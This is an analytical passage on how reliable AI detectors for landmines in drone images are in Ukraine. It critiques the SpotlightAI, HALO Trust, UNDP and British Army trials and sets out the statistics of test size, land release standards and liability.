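The share also depends on how much of the land is mined. Two teams that missed nothing would get these scores if ordnance lay on 1.71 per cent of Team A's land and 4.88 per cent of Team B's. Between 2022 and 2025 the organisation marked about 4.6 per cent of the land it surveyed in Ukraine as hazardous. Team B's share is therefore typical and Team A's is low, either because Team A missed ordnance or because its villages had less of it. Nobody searched the same ground twice, so the trial cannot show which explanation is correct.

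Random assignment does not help much with so few villages. Suppose four of the 15 villages each held one hazardous area and both teams found everything, so the software made no difference. The team with four villages would still find two or more of these areas in 27 per cent of random draws. The areas also vary in size, so one large minefield could account for most of the difference in mapped land.

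Some mistakes also raise the score on this measure. Team A's two areas averaged 0.93 hectares and Team B's averaged 1.95. If the areas were square, Team A could have matched Team B by drawing its boundaries 22 metres further out on every side, without finding another mine. Confirming a false alarm outside a minefield also enlarges the polygon and raises the score. Kyaw Lin Htut writes that accurate mapping should produce "tighter" polygons, which would lower the score.

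Paul Heslop, the United Nations' senior adviser on mine action in Ukraine, argues that the authorities define contaminated land too broadly and risk wasting time and money on ground that holds no explosives. Digi24's *Ucraina, presărată cu mine terestre la o scară nemaiîntâlnită* includes his comments in its account of a Guardian report.

The trial's other measure of accuracy is the average number of items found per disposal callout, a visit by disposal experts to deal with ordnance that someone has found. The average was 7.75 for Team B and 1.77 for Team A. One patch of scattered submunitions can raise it sharply, and a run of single shells lowers it. It doesn't measure how many items a team overlooked.

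The organisation could have learned more from the same flights if each team had also analysed the other's photographs. Items only on Team A's list would have shown what the software and its operators missed, and items only on Team B's list would have shown what people miss by eye. Items that both teams missed would still have gone uncounted.

### A year of survey figures

Kyaw Lin Htut also reports that, from March 2024 to early 2025, the organisation's teams used SpotlightAI at 13.4 per cent of survey sites, and that those sites accounted for 76.4 per cent of all the confirmed hazardous area mapped.

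Part of this probably comes from where teams choose to use the software. If 13 of 100 sites hold mines, and a team flies a drone only where residents describe explosions or abandoned ammunition, it will use the software at 13 per cent of sites, and nearly all the hazardous area it maps will be at those sites. This would happen even if the software marked nothing. Figures to October 2025 fit this explanation. Of the 6,600 hectares mapped with SpotlightAI, 5,250 were confirmed hazardous area, or about 80 per cent, compared with less than 5 per cent of all the land surveyed.

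The total also includes some land more than once, because the software counts a known hazardous area again when a clearance team flies over it before starting work. In September 2024 the software recorded more hazardous area than all the organisation's survey teams had mapped that month, and Kyaw Lin Htut names double counting as a possible reason. The 5,250 hectares (52.5 km²) are also slightly more than the 51 km² of suspected and confirmed hazardous land that the organisation reports for Ukraine between 2022 and 2025.

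Safe Pro supplied the usage data, and the organisation had not recorded person-hours during that period, so these figures cannot show whether the software saved work. Kyaw Lin Htut acknowledges that the study does not establish cause and effect and calls for larger samples. The 76.4 per cent figure shows that the software handled most of the mapped minefields, but not how many of them the teams would have found without it.

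### The earlier claims of speed

In November 2025, Safe Pro Group, the parent company of SpotlightAI's maker, and Norwegian People's Aid announced preliminary results from what they called an 18-month field study. Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025) lists the main claims, which look very different when compared with the final figures.

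| Preliminary claim | Closest figure in the final study |
|---|---|
| Over 800% higher productivity | 108% more hazardous area mapped per person-hour |
| 300% faster survey per team-hour | No gain in speed |
| 550% more items found per hectare | 84% more items per assigned hectare, from 31 items and 23 |
| About 50% lower labour cost per hectare | 52% fewer person-hours per hectare of hazardous area |

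Only the last claim is still supported, and only if "per hectare" refers to land that the team confirmed as hazardous. The 84 and 52 per cent figures come from the trial's totals and have the same weaknesses. The announcement may have used other data or definitions, but the final study does not explain the change.

An older claim, that Norwegian People's Aid cut its survey times by 90 per cent, is even harder to reconcile with the trial. It comes from a case study whose title is given in *Amazon Web Services Publishes SafePro Case Study for AI* (2024) by CISR, a centre for demining research at James Madison University. Team A spent 14 per cent of its hours on image analysis, or 22 per cent if other activities are left out. Software that eliminated this work could not have cut the team's total time by more than that. Most of the remaining time goes on travel, flying and reports, which SpotlightAI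 does not do.

### HALO Trust's "70 per cent accuracy"

HALO Trust, which employs 1,350 Ukrainians, began building its own detector with support from Amazon. According to its chief executive, James Cowan, quoted in Computer Weekly, people first had to find and label thousands of details in images by hand. HALO Trust says that trained staff must keep vetting the model to remove false positives and false negatives. To find false negatives, staff have to search images that the software left unmarked, so HALO's process at least requires them to check more than the software's marks.

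Reuters' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (April 2026) described HALO's use of AI on drone images. The full story, as The Straits Times printed it, reports "around 70 per cent accuracy" for the system but does not define accuracy or identify where HALO measured it. UNIAN's *Точность до 70%*, a Ukrainian retelling, instead reports that the system finds mines with an accuracy of up to 70 per cent.

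The 70% figure could be recall, precision or average precision. If it is recall, the software marks 70 of every 100 visible mines and misses 30, which is close to the best result on the American frames in SULAND_v2. If it is precision, seven of every ten marks are real, but the software might still miss most mines. The figure is unlikely to be the share of photographs that the software classifies correctly, because mines are so rare that a program that marked nothing would score far higher. An operator would treat unmarked ground differently under each reading, so the figure does not help in deciding whether to cancel a field.

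One of HALO's own drone pilots was less positive a year earlier. In January 2025, *Ucraina are un instrument inteligent contra Rusiei* quoted Valentyna Vystozopska, who was working near Kharkiv, as saying that the AI made more mistakes than people and could take a sunflower for a mine. CISR's *Drones and Tech Revolutionizing Landmine Clearance* (2025), also from that month, likewise describes the software as less accurate than people. Any operator can see that a sunflower is not a mine, and the airport and drone experiments suggest that such obvious errors draw attention and reduce trust. Vystozopska's remark does not show whether the software also missed mines, which a pilot would have had less chance to notice.

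HALO's drones flew for 85,800 minutes in 2024, covered almost 14 km² and helped staff identify more than 11,000 points of evidence, from mines to military positions. Near Kherson, a team using small drones found a line of anti-vehicle mines, on a track between trees, that an earlier survey without drones had missed. The account of this find does not mention AI, so it is evidence that aerial photographs are useful, not that AI detectors are.

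HALO's main argument for the software is speed. Matthew Abercrombie, its head of research, said in 2024 that a person could need two days to review drone images of a few hectares and that AI might need about an hour, according to Soha's *Không nơi nào an toàn*. If "a few" means three, reviewing all of the 2024 flights by eye would take about 930 working days, or a year for four people. An organisation of HALO's size could review at least a sample of its images this way and compare the results with the software's.

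In July 2025, some 50 participants in a two-day competition trained detectors on about 30,000 photographs from HALO and UADamage field operations (UNDP, *AI for demining*, 2025). Such photographs can show the faded paint and cracked casings that replicas lack.

### The United Nations trials

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) first tested drone systems in Ukraine in 2023. According to *Innovative technologies could rid Ukraine of landmines in 10 years*, it continued with three that had shown good results and planned a larger trial. In the second round, in May 2024, seven organisations searched ground where UNDP had recorded the position of every item it laid. *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine* (Crowther and Shepel, 2024) describes a 1.44-hectare area with 27 items, which imitated a confirmed hazardous area, and a 5.75-hectare area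 with six items, which imitated a suspected one. The items were real ordnance without explosive, some of it buried or partly hidden by plants. Each organisation had two days to scan both areas.

| Organisation | Sensors | Metal items found | Plastic items found | Surface items found | Buried items found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Cameras only | 57% | 62% | 78% | – |
| Five | Camera, magnetometer, electromagnetic scanner | 50% | – | – | 44% |
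| Seven | Camera and magnetometer | 71% | about 54% | – | 67% |

These figures are for the small area and are consistent with 14 metal and 13 plastic items, of which 18 lay on the surface and nine were buried. If those totals are right, organisation four found 14 of the surface items and two of the buried ones using only cameras. According to Crowther and Shepel, freshly dug earth or dead plants probably revealed some of the buried ones, because staff had laid the items only the day before testing began. A camera would find fewer buried mines after a season of rain and plant growth.

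UNDP's *Humanitarian mine action trials show promise of innovation in Ukraine* (2024) cites best detection rates of 78 per cent for surface items, around 70 per cent for metal and buried items, and 62 per cent for plastic ones, but no single team achieved all of these.

The best single team missed about four surface items, but at least one team found each item, so combining the teams' results recovered the misses. Together, the teams found 60 per cent of the buried items, which is no better than the 67 per cent that organisation seven found on the small area. Organisation seven probably missed the same buried items as the other teams, and none of the technologies reliably found buried plastic mines.

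Only three organisations searched the larger area, because faulty equipment, wind and wartime flight bans stopped the others. The area contained a single butterfly mine, which one of the three found using AI to recognise the object. That is encouraging for the detector, but the other two missed the kind of isolated plastic mine that a survey team most needs to find before cancelling land.

Crowther and Shepel publish no false-alarm rates. Old metal and debris on the range added noise to the calculation, and Crowther and Shepel recommend clearing up or recording such clutter before another trial. Without false-alarm rates, a high detection rate is hard to interpret, because a system can raise its detection rate by marking more objects. The results also measure people and software together, so they do not show how many finds came from the detector and how many from a person who looked again.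 Crowther and Shepel conclude that AI can speed up processing considerably but that human experts are still necessary for the final review.

Jamming affected the tests slightly but is a larger problem for HALO. According to Digi24, the charity has lost several drones to jamming and false position signals. Even if the drone survives, a false position signal can cause a correct detection to be mapped in the wrong place.

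### Project GARA

In the British Army's trial at Carver Barracks in Essex, small drones sent sensor data to soldiers of 33 Engineer Regiment, who used AI tools to locate and identify replica mines and munitions. The trial was part of Project Ground Area Reconnaissance and Assurance (GARA), which New Atlas describes as work towards the army's future equipment for dealing with explosive ordnance. Dstl announced the results on 2 April 2026, according to Joint Forces News' *Dstl AI-Powered Drones Identify Explosive Ordnance* (2026).

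The UK government says that this let the experts work faster. It does not report how long the work took with and without the tools, how many replicas the soldiers or the software missed, how many false alarms there were, or how soldiers treated marks they doubted. Major Mark Fetters, who leads the army's work on this equipment, says soldiers can stay away from the explosives while they look, a benefit that does not depend on accuracy.

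The trial's most distinctive claim is that developers can retrain the software quickly for new threats. According to TechEBlog, a technology blog, the system can update itself in minutes instead of weeks when operators send in a picture of something new. If that is right, soldiers could respond to a new type of mine on the day it appears. But the updated detector might work well only on the ground where they took the new pictures. If they retrain the software on pictures of replicas in one corner of the barracks and then test it on the same replicas, they repeat the random split that gave flattering results in the laboratory.

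Training on a new type can also lower a network's scores for the types it was already trained to detect, so every update needs a test on both old and new targets. The computing is quick, since a detector running at the 401 frames per second measured for YOLOv12-Small would process 5,000 test pictures in about 12 seconds. The hard part is collecting labelled pictures of older mine types from other places before the update is needed.

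More trials are due in 2026 and are meant to guide the purchase of a system that soldiers can carry. The most useful result for choosing a route through a minefield would be the number of replica mines that remained unmarked on lanes the soldiers judged safe.

### Units without the software

Not all demining teams in Ukraine have these tools. A State Emergency Service unit working near a HALO site in the Kharkiv region has started to survey with drones but cannot yet analyse the images with AI. Its commander, Mykyta Shulzhenko, told The Guardian that he hoped to have the technology soon, Digi24 reports. The gap matters because, according to the Kyiv Independent, the service and the armed forces do most of the demining in Ukraine.

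Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate* overgeneralizes Shulzhenko's point by applying it to the state emergency services as a whole. UNDP has given the State Emergency Service a Ukrainian system called Mines Eye, which combines a magnetometer with visual and infrared cameras and uses AI. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian rescuers receive Mines Eye aerial detection system from UNDP* reports that deminers surveyed more than 360 hectares with it over five months in the Kharkiv and Mykolaiv regions before the handover. Some of the service's units have therefore worked with AI, while others have not.

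HALO avoids some villages entirely because of the POM-3, a mine whose fuse reacts to footsteps. Drone photographs may be the only evidence about such places for a long time, and operators cannot send a deminer to check a doubtful mark.

Units that still search by eye could help test the software. Their operators list what they find without seeing a detector's marks, so their lists are independent of the detector, unlike those of SpotlightAI users. If someone later ran a detector over the same photographs, every confirmed item on the operators' lists that it failed to mark would be a known miss on real terrain.

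## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A detector that would miss some mines in the field can easily find every mine in a small trial. Gasser and Thomas (2000), in *The Problem of Evaluating the Performance of Landmine Detection Systems*, complain that developers report results such as "16 out of 16 targets found" without working out how much confidence those results justify.

### A test without misses

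If a detector's recall is *r* and each result is independent of the others, the chance that it finds all *n* targets is *r*ⁿ. A detector with a recall of 83 per cent will find 16 out of 16 in about one trial in 20. A clean test therefore shows a recall of at least *r*, at 95 per cent confidence, when

*r*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *r*

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's recall is at least *r* takes a test of about *n* = 3/(1 − *r*) targets with no misses. The 95 per cent means that a detector with a recall below *r* would detect every target at most one time in 20. A test with more targets can tolerate a few misses.

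| Recall to be shown | Targets needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.6% | 748 | 1,185 | 1,572 |

Gasser and Thomas calculate that demonstrating 99.6 per cent reliability takes 1,378 targets, because they also raise the confidence level to 99.6 per cent. They call a trial of that size completely unrealistic.

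Testers have to fix the number of targets and permitted misses before the test. If they keep adding targets after each miss until the result looks acceptable, a poor detector gets several chances to pass. A small test can also fail a good detector. A detector with 99 per cent recall would fail 45 per cent of tests that use 59 targets and allow no misses, but only 13 per cent of tests that use 124 targets and allow two.

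Exposing a poor detector takes a much smaller test than proving that a detector is very good. RF-DETR-Large, with its 67.5 per cent recall on the American frames, would have a 2 per cent chance of finding all of its first ten mines.

By this standard, the United Nations trial in Ukraine could support only modest claims. If the best team found 14 of 18 surface items, as the percentages published by Crowther and Shepel suggest, the result supports a claim of at least 56 per cent recall. Finding the single butterfly mine on the larger area supports a claim of at least 5 per cent.

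False alarms need to be tested separately, on ground known to be free of mines. Simonson's *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems* gives methods for choosing how much ground to search. If the software raises no false alarms over an area *A*, its false alarm rate is at most about 3/*A*. To show that software met the US Army's old limit of 0.5 false minefield alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to search 6 km² without a false alarm.

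### What counts as a target

Suppose a detector finds all 59 mines in a test, of which 50 are TM-62s and nine are butterfly mines. At 95 per cent confidence, the pooled result supports a recall of at least 95 per cent for that mixture, but the butterfly mine result alone supports only 72 per cent.

Pooling different kinds of ground has the same effect, so a team that works in tall grass needs a separate figure for it. Four mine types, three kinds of terrain and two seasons make 24 combinations. Showing 95 per cent recall in each combination takes 59 results, all of them hits, or 1,416 in total. The team could get these with 236 inert mines, 59 of each type, by laying them on each terrain in turn and flying over them in both seasons. The Oklahoma field that supplied the 34 datasets compared earlier has 27 anti-personnel mines, so detecting every one would support a claim of just under 90 per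 cent recall, and less for any one type.

Many photographs of one mine are worth less than the same number of photographs of different mines. If a detector finds three mines in 20 photographs each, it has 60 hits. But if the soil colour of each spot decides whether the detector sees the mine, the 20 photographs of it all give the same answer and the test has three targets, which shows a recall of 37 per cent. Statisticians usually estimate the worth of *k* photographs of one mine as

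*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same mine. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 photographs are worth about two separate mines.

Torrione, Collins and Morton (2014), in *Experiment design for measuring the probability of detection in remote sensing*, work out when it is better to fly over the same target again and when to lay a new one. Another flight may be cheaper than a new target, but it adds less information. The 3,856 mine labels in the American part of SULAND_v2 mark appearances in video frames from ten folders, so they presumably represent far fewer separate mines.

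The rule for a clean test also assumes that different mines give independent results. Gasser and Thomas accept that a patch of difficult soil could break this assumption but consider the consequences negligible. With a camera, the consequences can be large, because the light or weeds at the time of the survey can affect every mine in a field. Testing on 59 mines in one field shows only how the detector performs in that field. To show that it reaches the same recall in at least 95 per cent of new fields, a team would need to test it in 59 randomly chosen fields, each with enough mines to measure recall.

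The result also applies only to the software version and threshold tested. No count exists for some weapons, such as the new combinations of munition and fuse that Hewitson and Timtchenko describe.

### The 99.6 per cent figure

In *Why we need standards*, Smith writes that a 1996 conference in Copenhagen agreed on a clearance standard of 99.6 per cent, which the UN published in 1997. Smith, who later spent 11 years on the board that reviewed the standards and is openly hostile to UNMAS, says nobody could check whether clearance had met it. Deminers try to clear everything anyway, and an inspector cannot calculate the share of mines removed without knowing how many there were.

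According to Mansfield's *The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS)* (2001), UNMAS began reviewing the standards in October 1999, partly because people in the field found them incomplete and inconsistent. The replacement, IMAS, was due to take effect on 1 October 2001. Its current definition of cleared land requires the removal or destruction of "all specified EO [explosive ordnance] hazards to a specified depth" and sets no percentage. The 99.6 per cent figure is therefore no longer part of the international standards, although a country could still set a percentage in its own rules.

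### What the standards now ask for

The test for releasing land is now "all reasonable effort", and each country's mine action authority decides what that means, according to GICHD's *Land Release Research Agenda*. Sri Lanka's national mine action standard *SLNMAS 04* (2024), for example, sets minimum requirements for releasing land and refers to separate chapters on survey, manual clearance, mechanical demining and battle area clearance, but not to one on drones.

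The international land release standard changed in January 2026, in its first major revision since 2008. According to an UNMAS report of an April meeting, the new text merges two older standards and divides the work into "intrusive" and "non-intrusive" instead of technical and non-technical. Authorities now release land based on whether the evidence meets national criteria, whichever activity produced it. Remote sensing can also do the job of technical survey "when properly trialed".

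That phrase could let drone images count for much more than they did, but the report does not specify how many targets a proper trial needs. Rabie Al Jawashi, who runs a demining organisation in Libya, said that the question of whether drone survey can stand alone had been unsettled since his group first flew drones in 2016. Libya's national mine action centre was worried about how to include AI in national standards while remaining accountable to communities. The next revisions will cover technical survey, non-technical survey and risk management.

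James Cowan of HALO Trust called the new standard a "permission structure" for cancelling land that does not need clearing. HALO's workforce had fallen from about 11,500 to 7,500 in under 18 months, so it has good reason to want faster release. Fadi Alsaleh, who directs Syria's new mine action centre, said the main difficulty was balancing speed and evidence. The course at the Serbian Mine Action Centre uses drone images more cautiously, for mapping and planning that do not themselves release land.

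Quality checks cover the organisation as well as its results. In its 2021 guidance on all reasonable effort, UNMAS asks authorities to accredit organisations, monitor them in the field and record the evidence behind each decision. Organisations also have to test their equipment regularly. For a detector, that could mean running every new version on a fixed set of labelled images that the developers never use for training.

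### Adding land and removing it

The same guidance, which is older than the 2026 standard, gives examples of criteria that a country might adopt.

| Decision | Example of sufficient evidence |
|---|---|
| Mark as suspected | Written testimony with a map, supported by two other witnesses |
| Mark as confirmed | One visible mine |
| Cancel after non-technical survey | Three years of cultivation to a depth of 10 cm, confirmed by the landowner and two other informants |
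| Reduce after technical survey | A mine detection dog over the whole area, or manual clearance of at least a quarter of it |

A single photograph can therefore put land on the map, but none of the examples for taking it off mentions photographs.

Evidence for adding land can also be wrong. In one of the guidance's fictional cases, which draw on field experience, surveyors recorded a confirmed area after seeing what looked like mines from a distance. A technical survey team then opened lanes to them and found empty casings. The mistake caused some unnecessary work. In another case, deminers found nothing in over 60 per cent of the areas they cleared, and the authority concluded that its surveyors were marking too much land.

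The more likely land is to be mined, the larger the test must be before a photograph with no detections can help remove that land from the suspected area. Suppose a team will leave a cell unchecked only if the chance of a mine is at most 1 per cent, because it considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a needless check. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. If the chance of a mine was 10 per cent before the flight, the miss rate must be no more than 9 per cent, which takes a test of 32 targets without a miss to show. If the chance was 50 per cent, the miss rate must be no more than 1 per cent, which takes 299 targets without a miss. These counts apply only to the kinds of mine in the test, so a test on surface targets, however large, cannot show that the miss rate for buried mines is low enough.

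Keeley, a former British Army bomb-disposal officer writing in *Counter-IED Report* (2026), argues that survey must leave no more risk than clearance does, and proposes a limit of one in a million. For dense minefields and cluster strikes, he would measure the distances between the items found and search until six standard deviations past the last one. If the distances follow a normal distribution, hardly any items lie further out.

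The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the distances follow a normal curve. Distances cannot be negative and often include a few very large ones, so the curve may fit badly at the long distances that determine the risk. Without the curve, a team would need about three million distances, none of them too long, to show a risk of one in a million. The distances also leave out every mine that the search missed. Keeley accepts that the method does not suit scattered mines and says that researchers first have to check it against clearance records.

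### Who is liable

The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require states to clear their land but leave liability to national law. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* compares the national standards of four countries.

| Country | If released land proves mined |
|---|---|
| Jordan | The government is liable once it has formally accepted the land |
| Laos | The demining organisation must clear the land again if an investigation finds that it broke the standards and it is still operating; national law decides any compensation |
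| Lebanon | The organisation is liable only if an independent investigation finds misconduct or a breach of the process |
| Mozambique | The organisation remains responsible for its work, and the national authority takes on no liability for what is left |

A mine missed by software would therefore have different consequences in different countries. In Lebanon, an organisation that had cancelled a field partly because the detector had marked nothing in the images would have to show that it had followed the process. Records of the detector's version, threshold and test results, and of who searched those images, could help. In Mozambique, the same records might not be enough.

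Investigators also have to establish which decision was wrong. In another UNMAS case, someone found a mine near a community where deminers had worked. Clearance reports showed that the mine lay outside the area the deminers had been told to search, so the authority found them not responsible and reviewed its criteria for cancelling land. GICHD warns that fear of liability claims can make authorities hesitate to accept land.

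### A trial that includes the operator

The counts above apply only to what the trial tests, so a trial of the detector alone does not cover an operator who removes correct marks or stops looking at unmarked ground. Singh and Szajnfarber write that military testing has concentrated on the equipment, although changing only the operator's role altered the results in their simulation.

A trial of both reliability and operator reliance needs a seeded test field. Laying the mines disturbs the plants that normally hide them, as Gasser and Thomas point out, so the plants should grow back before the flight. The researchers then divide the photographs into two sets. Half the operators read the first set with the detector's marks and the second without, and the other half do the reverse. Half of each group starts without marks, in case the marks change how people search afterwards. This way, operators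 read every piece of ground both with and without marks, but no operator sees the same mine twice. In the trial at Norwegian People's Aid, the ground read with marks did not overlap with the ground read without them.

The researchers also put errors into the advice, because a good detector might make too few on its own to show how operators respond to them. They delete marks from real mines and add marks to stones or rubbish, choosing errors like those the detector makes in practice. The table gives an invented result for 60 mines, with 20 marks deleted.

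| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of 40 mines the software marked | 32 | 38 |
| Found, of 20 mines it left unmarked | 16 | 8 |
| All mines found | 48 | 46 |

The marks helped operators find the marked mines but made them miss half of the unmarked mines they would otherwise have found. A difference of two in the total could easily be chance, and the total alone would hide both effects. The researchers would also count the false marks that operators confirmed and the correct marks they removed, and time how long the operators took.

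Such a trial takes many hours when targets are rare. If one photograph in a hundred shows a mine, a trial with 60 mines needs 6,000 photographs, which take 300 hours to search by eye at 3 minutes each. Twenty operators could share the work. Each would read 600 photographs, six of them with a mine, so that one person reads each photograph with the marks and another reads it without them. Six mines are too few to measure any one operator well, so the results would describe the group.

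People also behave differently when they know the ground is safe. Gasser and Thomas doubt whether it is ethical to let deminers believe that a safe test area is mined. This problem is easier to solve with photographs, because a supervisor can mix test photographs into an operator's normal work. Operators would agree to this beforehand without knowing which photographs are tests, and the supervisor would remove the tests before anyone draws the map.

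For army engineers, the researchers could use similar photographs with a time limit and ask for a passable lane instead of a list of mines. They would then count the chosen lanes that contain a mine. If 59 lanes chosen on separate pieces of ground were all free of mines, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of lanes chosen this way on similar ground are mine-free.
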